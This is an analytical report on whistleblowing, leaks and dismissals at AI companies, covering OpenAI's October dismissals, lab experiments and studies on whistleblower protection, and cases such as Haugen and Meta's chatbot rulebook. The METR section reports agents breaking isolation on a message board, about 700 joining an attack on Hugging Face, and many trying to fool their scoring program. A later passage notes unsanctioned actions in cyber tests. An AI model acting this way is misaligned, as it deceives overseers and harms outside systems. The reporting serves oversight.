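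OpenAI denied this. It told the *New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, lists other reasons Aschenbrenner says the company gave. He had told a think tank and, in a private message, a friend that the government would probably take over the development of human-level AI, and OpenAI felt that he had "engaged on policy in a way they didn't like". Aschenbrenner says such conversations were normal at OpenAI.

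In both accounts he sent a document to outsiders, but they differ on whether anything in it was confidential. Anyone with the document and the rules of the time could probably settle that quickly. The company's motive is harder to establish, because a company can use a real breach of the rules as an excuse to dismiss someone for another reason. It would help to know whether colleagues who had shared similar drafts, but had not annoyed anyone with a security memo, kept their jobs.

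If his account is right, sending the memo to the board was internal whistleblowing, and sharing the other document outside the company was ordinary research. If OpenAI's account is right, sharing that document was a leak, though apparently not a very harmful one. He also said he gave up nearly $1 million in equity by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, which left him free to describe what happened.

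### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice-president who led its product policy team. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

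Neither side has published evidence. The dispute is about conduct at work, and the executive's objections may have nothing to do with it. But a dismissal soon after a disagreement can frighten colleagues who cannot know the true reason.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

The October dismissals are harder to classify, because much of the researchers' work was talking to outsiders. OpenAI had shared confidential information with evaluators for some time. In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version and access to raw reasoning. Its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication.

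The inquiry into the break-in was larger and more hurried. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

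The investigators read over 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an improvised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI to do this and warned that it was often unreliable. About 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and aimed to fool the program that scored them.

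OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how the company investigated and planned to fix the problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR said that, apart from the removals it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

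METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. The investigators wrote that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. A person in that job often has to explain internal systems to outsiders, and each explanation may include something the agreement doesn't quite cover.

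### The October dismissals

News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

All three had been outspoken. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes their posts from September, the month of Coxon's resignation. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. These posts may have been a motive for the dismissals, or they may show that OpenAI tolerated criticism. There is some support for the second reading, since many other employees at OpenAI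 and elsewhere had said similar things and kept their jobs.

The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the rules for the inquiry were still taking shape |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
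| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak described his dismissal in more detail in posts that Forlini quotes. He wrote that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. He said he received the reason verbally, not in writing.

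Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. This work required talking to people outside OpenAI. The source for the reason Balesni reports is *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three supporters of AI whistleblowers.

Wang's case seems to involve no disclosure. In the letter they published on October 8, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the executive's emails arrived mixed with Wang's own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, they wrote, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If that is the whole story, dismissal was a harsh response to a mistake the company helped cause. OpenAI disputes the researchers' overall account but has not said publicly what it thinks is wrong with this part.

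In the letter, the three also denied giving *The Information* the material for its September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised security concerns, and said they did not know who had. They said the article had damaged their efforts to limit models that people cannot monitor. They denied telling the press about their dismissals. They had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had put this accusation to them or given them a chance to answer it.

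They asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its models, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. Clear rules on working with outside organisations would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals.

### What OpenAI has said and not said

OpenAI's first statement accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a second statement, in which OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported.

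The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not link this to METR or the break-in. The Straits Times, however, reported that the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The company may have been careful about what it would confirm.

The dispute centres on whether OpenAI's policies were "clear". Korbak and his colleagues say the inquiry had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. Dated copies of those policies would show who is right, and publishing them would reveal no technical secrets. OpenAI has not said which rules the three broke, what information they shared, who received it or whether it caused any harm.

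Employers often stay quiet about dismissals to protect privacy and avoid lawsuits, so the silence is not evidence of guilt. But OpenAI chose to publicly accuse the three while withholding the details they would need to defend themselves. It could have asked an independent lawyer to review the evidence and publish a summary, as it did after Altman's dismissal in 2023.

News emerged later in October that OpenAI's check of the researchers' phones had reportedly found disappearing messages, which the researchers had turned on in Signal chats with Greenblatt, then still at Redwood, according to Constantin. Many people use this setting for all their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but someone passing on secrets would use it too. Because the setting deletes messages, OpenAI may be unable to show that the chats contained confidential information, and the researchers may be unable to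 show that they didn't. The three say they never shared such information with anyone outside the company.

On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked for a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13, but a letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to reply.

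### Authorised work, a leak or whistleblowing

Suppose a researcher tells an evaluator how a company's software repository works. If she does so during an inquiry, to explain how agents built a message board inside it, she is doing authorised work. If she repeats the explanation to the same evaluator a month later, during an argument about the company's next model, it is probably a leak. It may also be whistleblowing if it reveals that managers are ignoring a dangerous flaw and the evaluator can do something about it.

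During the inquiry, Greenblatt was both an authorised investigator who could read OpenAI's transcripts and a researcher at an independent organisation, with his own opinions about AI safety. A message that was proper to send him as an investigator could have been improper to send him as an outside researcher, and a phone check might not reveal which role the sender had in mind.

The label "whistleblower" does not fit the researchers' own defence well, because they say that they followed the rules and did their jobs, not that they broke the rules to expose a danger. If this is true, OpenAI dismissed them for authorised work, and they neither leaked nor blew the whistle. If it is false, some of what they shared was a leak, and it would count as whistleblowing only if it also revealed wrongdoing or danger. On the day the news broke, when outsiders knew very little about what the three had shared,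 Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers.

The law might not help them under either version, because of the gap in protection for people who talk to evaluators. Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures of this kind, though he also points out that a lawful dismissal can still be wrong. His caution is reasonable for information about how models work, since a private safety group has no public duty to keep it secure. It is less convincing for evidence of a danger that the company has already asked the same group to investigate.

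There is not enough public evidence to judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss any of the three. Its handling of the dismissals is easier to criticise. On September 12 Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea, and at the end of the month OpenAI signed an accord at the White House that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals became public two days later. Koch and his co-authors see this as hypocrisy. OpenAI could answer that a company that gives outsiders more access needs stricter rules about what staff tell them, but it would then have to explain those rules.

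### Evidence from unemployment benefits

Neither individual cases nor surveys conducted afterwards can show how much the fear of retaliation matters in general. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a method that avoids this problem.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared employees' complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, as American states changed their unemployment benefits at different times. Employees complained more when benefits were more generous. Higher benefits make losing a job less painful, but they do not make a factory more dangerous or a manager more vindictive. The likely explanation is that some employees had seen problems all along but could not risk losing their jobs by reporting them.

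This is better evidence of deterrence than a survey of intentions because it concerns real complaints. However, a state that raises benefits may also have stronger unions or a government friendlier to workers, and either could also encourage complaints.

The effect would not be the same size at AI companies. In 2025 California paid at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits, normally for up to 26 weeks. The maximum of $11,700 is about 2% of the $557,000 that a typical Anthropic engineer reportedly earns in a year. Someone who loses a job for misconduct may receive no benefits, and companies treat leaking as misconduct. For a well-paid researcher, the equivalent of a higher benefit would be secure equity, a lawyer paid by someone else, or a rival company willing to hire her.

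Like the SEC's figures, the results concern complaints to a government agency and provide little evidence about calls to reporters. But they support the claim that some people stay silent because the consequences of speaking are too severe, and that they speak when those consequences become less severe.

### Deterrence and backlash

OpenAI's exit agreements provide rare evidence that such agreements keep people silent at an AI company. Jacob Hilton had left OpenAI about a year before the *Vox* articles. After the company released him from his promise, he wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The Right to Warn letter appeared 12 days after the release. Most of the former OpenAI employees who signed it gave their names, while the four who still worked there did not. The press coverage may also have encouraged them, and they had probably begun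 planning the letter earlier, but the agreement had plainly kept Hilton silent.

The exit agreements probably damaged OpenAI's reputation more than most of the criticism they prevented would have. The October dismissals led to a public letter, weeks of news stories, questions from Congress and renewed attention to the break-in. They also didn't stop the leaks. The Axios article that drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources at OpenAI and Anthropic appeared less than two months later.

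Outsiders can't count the disclosures a company deters, so punishment can appear to backfire even when it reduces disclosure. Suppose 10 employees would talk if there were no penalty. A strict policy silences six of them, and a badly handled dismissal angers two others into talking. Outsiders see six disclosures, two of them caused by the dismissal, and decide that the policy has failed. Without the policy there would have been 10. Hilton's case became visible only because OpenAI lifted the restriction, and similar cases will stay hidden at companies that never do so.

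A lack of disclosures also doesn't prove that secrecy agreements prevented them. The company may have nothing to hide, and someone who says she would have spoken but for her contract may be overestimating her willingness to speak.

Penalties also affect who speaks and how. People with savings, famous names or very strong convictions can withstand them, so their views become overrepresented. Others may switch to a route that is harder to trace. Korbak's conversations with METR left a trail, since everyone knew he was the contact, whereas an anonymous call to a reporter might leave much less. If employees conclude that talking to an evaluator can get them fired, some will say nothing and some will call the reporter, who has signed no confidentiality agreement and is less likely to understand what they are describing.

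## Whether legal protection and rewards bring true reports or false ones

Legal protection makes reporting less risky for employees who have found a real danger, but also for those who have misread a test or who expect to be fired and want the law to prevent it.

Supporters of protection mostly have in mind employees who keep valuable information to themselves. LawAI thinks there are many of them, and that almost anything that makes the law clearer and reporting easier will bring more of them forward. Critics worry that protection will also encourage false reports. Anechiarico and Jacobs, who studied New York's city government in the 1990s, wrote that some "poorly performing employees" would file claims to keep their jobs or to harass their supervisors.

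Evidence from real workplaces rarely settles whether legal protection and rewards bring true reports or false ones, because nobody can count the wrongdoing that stays hidden or be sure which claims were false. Economists can count both unreported wrongdoing and false claims in laboratory experiments.

### A game of misconduct and reports

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, describe a game that 648 people, nearly all students, played for money at the University of Hamburg. They played 30 rounds in groups of four, which changed every round. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander, who made no decisions but lost points if the employer misbehaved. A round went as follows:

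1. The employer learns whether the employee is productive or unproductive, then decides whether to misbehave. Misconduct earns the employer 50 points, but the fine for it is 60.
2. The employee decides whether to report the employer, giving one answer in case the employer has misbehaved and another in case not.
3. The prosecutor, who knows only whether there is a report, decides whether to investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth.
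4. The employer decides whether to replace the employee.

Employees earned 40 points if they kept the job and nothing if they lost it. A productive employee was worth 80 points to the employer, an unproductive one 30 and a replacement 70, so employers had a reason to replace unproductive employees whatever they reported. The prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating an innocent employer and nothing by leaving one alone. If the employer was guilty, the prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by doing nothing.

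In one version of an experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, employers could dismiss anyone. In another, they could not dismiss an employee who had reported them, even falsely. The researchers meant the second version to resemble laws that protect anyone who reasonably believes their report is true, on the assumption that every report looks plausible at first.

| Result | No protection | Any report protects the employee |
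|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that escaped detection | 29% | 38% |
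| Employers who misbehaved, with an unproductive employee | 38% | 39% |
| Employers who misbehaved, with a productive employee | 42% | 56% |

Both sides were right about reporting, since protected employees exposed more of the real misconduct and many more of them made false accusations. But employers behaved no better (the rise from 42% to 56% was not statistically significant), and more misconduct escaped detection because prosecutors ignored about a third of the reports.

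The prosecutors' caution made some sense. If a fraction p of reports are true, a prosecutor loses 20 − 10p points on average by investigating a report and 20p by ignoring it, so investigating is better only when p is above two-thirds. The share of true reports was 71% without protection, just above that threshold, and 58% with it, so a prosecutor who cared only about points should have ignored every report made with protection.

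False reports only partly explain why prosecutors investigated less often when employees were protected. In two further versions, a report protected the employee only if the prosecutor investigated it, and one of these also required the investigation to confirm misconduct. This second condition cut false reports by unproductive employees from 72% to 19%, and by productive ones from 27% to 5%, while true reports hardly changed. The share of reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both versions, compared with 93% when nobody had protection, even though reports were slightly less reliable without it. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underrate reports from protected employees.

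Protection looked better when the replacement was worth only 30 points, which left employers with no business reason to dismiss anyone. Employees reported about half of the real misconduct without protection and more than 90% with it. Protection also reduced misconduct by employers with an unproductive employee from 50% to 32%, but false reports rose from about 5% to between 48% and 61%. This version may be closer to a frontier AI company, where good replacements are scarce.

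Real employees would probably lie less than the students did. A false report carried no penalty in the game, but making a baseless accusation at work can ruin someone's prospects. Employees in the game also always knew what the employer had done, so it left out honest mistakes, which are probably a bigger concern than lies at an AI company.

### Paying for reports

Protection limits what an employee can lose, while a reward can leave her better off than if she had stayed silent. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for cheating the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

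Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 13% each for the media and industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in all other industries. Health care employees can often claim a reward because the government pays many of the bills.

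The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how hierarchical its companies were. But the sample contained only 27 cases of employee whistleblowing, and health care may differ from other industries in ways that nobody measured.

They also checked whether rewards encouraged false claims by counting shareholder lawsuits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. These weak suits were less common in health care. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because an employee's baseless claim would not appear in the data unless a shareholder sued over it.

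*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. After an appeals court decision increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, courts in its region received 6.9% more of these lawsuits than they otherwise would have, and the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average one. The share of lawsuits that the department joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have told the company first.

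Some of these results could have other explanations. Officials may need longer for unclear claims as well as promising ones, and one of the decisions strengthened whistleblowers' position in settlement talks. The department's willingness to join a larger share of the lawsuits is better evidence, because that share would likely have fallen if the money had mainly attracted worthless claims.

Dey and colleagues also found that whistleblowers' income fell by about $6,500 a year in the long term, while their expected reward was about $140,000. For an Anthropic engineer earning the reported median of $557,000, that reward would equal about three months' pay.

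A larger problem for AI is that these rewards are a share of the money the government recovers, and it recovers nothing for a danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced, contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues would add fines for retaliation, but not for the danger itself. Rewards therefore suit reports of broken rules. For example, an employee whose company lied to a federal customer about a model's safety tests might already be able to sue under the False Claims Act.

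### The Sarbanes-Oxley complaints

Whistleblowers' advocates were delighted when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and one described its protection for corporate employees as "the promised land". Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined every administrative decision from the Act's first three years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates the complaints, had resolved 361 and found for the employee in 13. Administrative judges reviewed 93 of OSHA's decisions and found for the employee in six.

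Employees did no better later. By May 2011 OSHA had upheld 21 complaints and dismissed 1,211, the Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported. Companies' lawyers had told the Center (2010) that employees lost because their complaints were weak or concerned "garden-variety" disagreements at work.

Moberly found that most employees lost before anyone ruled on the facts. OSHA rejected two-thirds of the cases, and judges rejected 95%, because the cases did not meet the law's formal requirements. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor, or had reported fraud in general instead of fraud against shareholders. When judges considered whether the report had caused the punishment, employees won 56% of the time, though few cases got that far. At OSHA they won only 11% of the time, which Moberly attributes partly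 to the agency's tight budget and its own regulations.

This record doesn't show how many of the reports were false. Officials were deciding whether a company had illegally punished someone, and an employee who was right about a fraud could still lose by missing a deadline. But the record does show how little a generous statute can achieve. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new protection led employees to expose more fraud, although their data ended only about two years after the protection became law.

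Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 2010. But the AI bill also sends complaints to the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, so tight budgets and strict readings of the law could hurt AI staff too.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who has read about the law in the news but not its definitions might speak up and then discover that it doesn't cover her, which would leave her worse off than if the law had never passed.

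### Claims that nobody can settle

Once investigators have a company's invoices, contracts and bank records, they can usually tell whether it committed fraud by inventing sales. Some reports about AI are just as easy to check. If a company announced a safety test that it never ran, the missing records will show this. A flaw in a test environment takes more skill to confirm, but engineers can try to reproduce it.

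A forecast that the next model will escape human control is much harder to verify. Officials could read every document, interview the whole team and still disagree. Later events may not settle the question either. Suppose ten employees each warn of a separate 10% chance of disaster, and nothing happens. Even if all ten were right about the odds, there was a 35% chance that nothing would happen (0.9¹⁰), so ten apparent false alarms are only weak evidence that the employees exaggerated.

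Insincere reports are also harder to expose when they are forecasts. An employee about to lose her job would struggle to fake company accounts, but she could easily claim to fear a future harm.

The AI bill protects an employee who was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. In a fraud case, the company's records help a judge decide what it was reasonable to believe, but with a forecast, the judge has to examine how the employee reached it. The judge could sensibly ask what she had seen herself, whether she had looked for an innocent explanation, and whether some competent researchers with the same information would share her worry. Her manager's disagreement should not be enough to defeat her claim, since experts often disagree about AI. But she should have to show more than sincerity, because otherwise anyone at risk of dismissal could use a general fear of AI to protect their job.

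Protecting only confirmed reports worked well against lies in the Hamburg game, but it would be a bad rule for AI. If investigators could confirm only 30% of real dangers, an employee who was right would have a 70% chance of getting no protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend the rule even for ordinary misconduct, because real cases can take years. They mention a geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer and lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

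### Why the agency needs technical staff

The prosecutors in Hamburg needed two-thirds of reports to be true because they lost 20 points for a wasted investigation and saved only 10 by catching a guilty employer. An agency that deals with possible catastrophes should accept many more false alarms. If catching a real danger saved 400 points instead of 10, investigating would be worthwhile when more than one report in 21 was true.

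That calculation assumes that the agency has enough people to investigate every report. If it doesn't, someone has to decide which to read first, and anyone who can't follow a test record will tend to rely on the writer's job title or the company's denial. Technical staff can discard a confused report in an hour and notice when a dull one describes something serious. They could also check a company's reassurances more easily.

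Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, where most staff have technical backgrounds. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to require companies to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. In the United States, LawAI wanted reports to go to an agency experienced in handling sensitive AI information, and suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

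### Use of the new reporting routes

It is too early to say whether the new routes attract good reports. Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use the EU's channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which should help officials sort mistakes from real problems. AIWI adds that the AI Office can assess a concern and reply even if it involves no breach of the law. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool.

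No figures seem to exist for California either, although SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to publish anonymised information about whistleblowers' reports every year from 2027. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to use a confidential online portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

When the figures appear, the total number of reports alone would not reveal much, because fifty reports could mean fifty dangers or one rumour that fifty people had heard. It would be more useful to know how many reports led officials to demand documents or test a model, and how many they confirmed, rejected or could not resolve.

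## What public disclosures have achieved and what they have cost

Public disclosures are easier to judge than confidential reports, because the accusation, the company's reply, and some of the consequences are on record. The important questions about each case below are what the disclosure revealed, whether it was accurate, whether outsiders could have learned it otherwise, what changed, and who was harmed.

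### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, was both a leaker and a whistleblower who used external channels. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in May 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them that September. In October she revealed her name on television and testified to a Senate subcommittee.

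The documents included 19 internal studies on teenagers' health, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative*. The public broadcaster GPB reported that in one study, 13.5% of British teenage girls said Instagram, which Facebook owns, worsened suicidal thoughts. In another, 17% of teenage girls said their eating disorders got worse after using Instagram.

The documents were genuine, but Facebook said the press had taken them out of context, and it published an annotated version. In one annotation, it said that a slide showed that teenagers who were less satisfied with their lives were more likely to blame Instagram for how they felt. This is a fair point, because an unhappy teenager may blame an app that had little to do with her unhappiness, and a survey of opinions can't settle whether she is right. But it doesn't address the complaint that Facebook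 had seen worrying results and kept them private. The documents are good evidence of what the company knew, but they are weaker evidence of how Instagram affects teenagers.

Academics were already studying social media and teenagers, so outsiders could have learned about the possible harm without the leaked documents. But the documents also revealed what Facebook's own researchers had told their managers, which mattered most in court. The news site Context reported that dozens of American lawsuits over child safety drew heavily on the documents because they showed that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls.

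Within two weeks of the first story, Facebook also paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram. Congress was slower. In 2022, the two senators who led the subcommittee that heard Haugen testify introduced a bill on children's online safety. The Senate passed it in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters described a leaked Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, found that the rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give people false medical information, and help someone argue that Black people were "dumber" than white people.

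Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called such examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, although Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

Anyone could have discovered the behaviour by posing as a child and talking to the chatbot, but they could not have told whether it was a malfunction. Only the rulebook showed that the company had decided to permit the behaviour.

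Meta removed the passages within about two weeks of the reporter's questions. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter to Meta that he had already written to the company about AI chatbots in September 2023. OpenAI changed its exit agreements just as quickly once *Vox* published them. Written rules may be the easiest thing for a leak to change when the company can delete them and nobody wants to defend them in public.

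The source has stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they faced any consequences for the leak. It probably did Meta little harm besides embarrassment. The programmer Simon Willison thought it understandable that the document was confidential, but he also called documents like it some of the best available descriptions of how AI systems should behave (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had been publishing a comparable document, its Model Spec, since 2024.

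### The Axios report on unreleased models

Unlike both earlier cases, the Axios report of November 24, 2026 contains no internal documents. Its main claim is that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Mills reported that some insiders thought the problem was fixable, but others were not convinced.

In the replies Axios published, the companies did not deny the report's central claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

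Much of the background was already public:

- In August, Anthropic had described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plans to release the model and called it one of many exploratory versions.
- OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.
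- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.
- Samuel Marks of Anthropic had said under his own name that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Fortune (2026) reported.

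This record makes the sources more believable, but it also means they added less new information than the headline suggests. They mainly revealed the arguments inside the companies and described models newer than any the companies had discussed publicly. Anthropic had called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, while the sources described models "far more powerful" than the public ones. The two descriptions may refer to different models, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

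The word "many" is also hard to interpret. Suppose the two companies employ 10,000 people between them. If only 5% held this view, a good reporter would have 500 potential sources and could find two dozen as easily as if 80% held it. Some of Mills's sources were also outside the companies. An independent, anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence of how common the view is.

It is too early to know what the report will change. OpenAI adopted its new requirements before the article appeared, so the article can't have caused them. The problem it describes affects several competing companies, so it is harder to fix than a bad rule at one of them. When protests led Google to give up Project Maven, other companies took over the work.

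### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, had become sentient. He had reached this view after exchanging thousands of messages with it. Fortune (2022) reports that he took his evidence to Google first, but a vice-president and the head of responsible innovation rejected it. Google told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it".

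Most researchers who commented agreed with Google that LaMDA was not sentient. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired, said that systems like LaMDA model how people express themselves in text but develop no intent of their own. Gary Marcus called the claim of sentience "nonsense on stilts", according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

Lemoine's evidence could not support his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient, although nobody has proved him wrong, because no test settles whether a machine is conscious. LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it would probably have talked about feelings whether or not it had any. Lemoine had also assembled his published interview from several conversations, and in one question he told the chatbot he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. In a fairer test, he would also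 have asked it to explain why it was not sentient.

Google put Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and dismissed him in July, after about seven years at the company. CNN (2022) reported that Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had violated its employment and data security policies. By April 2023 he was comparing people's relationship with AI to owners' relationship with their dogs, and Fortune (2023) noted that many experts still disagreed with him.

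Outsiders couldn't check Lemoine's claim when he made it, because Google had not released LaMDA. Within a year they could talk to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA, and see how easily such systems produce talk of feelings. If Google had given a few independent researchers earlier access, they might have answered Lemoine more convincingly than its own reviewers could.

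### The Q* reports

On November 22, 2023, the day after OpenAI announced that Sam Altman would return as chief executive, Reuters reported an explanation for his dismissal. Several researchers had reportedly written to the board about a discovery, connected with a project called Q*, that could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people called the letter and the algorithm key developments before the dismissal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Capital Brief's *Letter about AI 'breakthrough' prompted ousting of Altman* noted that Reuters had not seen the letter.

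Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* soon reported that the board had never received such a letter. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, wrote that they had not done so to slow OpenAI's work. WilmerHale's later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety.

The sources were right that Q* existed but probably wrong about its part in the dismissal. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" a week later, and in 2024 Reuters reported that Q* was an earlier name for the project behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. Any researchers who worried about Q* in 2023 look less foolish now, because today's most alarming models also rely on reasoning, but that doesn't make the story about the letter true.

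Another supposed staff letter appeared briefly online the same week, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of "deceit and manipulation", and Elon Musk shared it on X. Platformer reported that the board had not received that letter either. People were willing to believe almost any account because the directors refused to explain themselves.

### How errors arise and how reporters catch them

Employees who think their company's models are under control have little reason to call a journalist, so a reporter who waits for calls will hear mostly from worried employees. Reporters can reduce this bias by approaching people who haven't volunteered, including those likely to disagree with the callers. Leaked documents have a similar bias, because the leaker decides which ones to copy.

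Readers also can't tell whether two anonymous sources are independent. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of being wrong about a letter. If they learned of it separately, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If both heard about it from the same colleague, the chance is still about 20%, and adding more sources who heard it from that colleague doesn't lower it. Careful reporters therefore ask each source how they learned of the letter.

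Missing context causes errors even when a document is accurate. A slide may summarise a survey badly, and a later memo may correct it. The most useful check is to show the company the document or describe it in detail, as Reuters did with Meta's rulebook. The company can then confirm it, supply missing context or point out a mistake.

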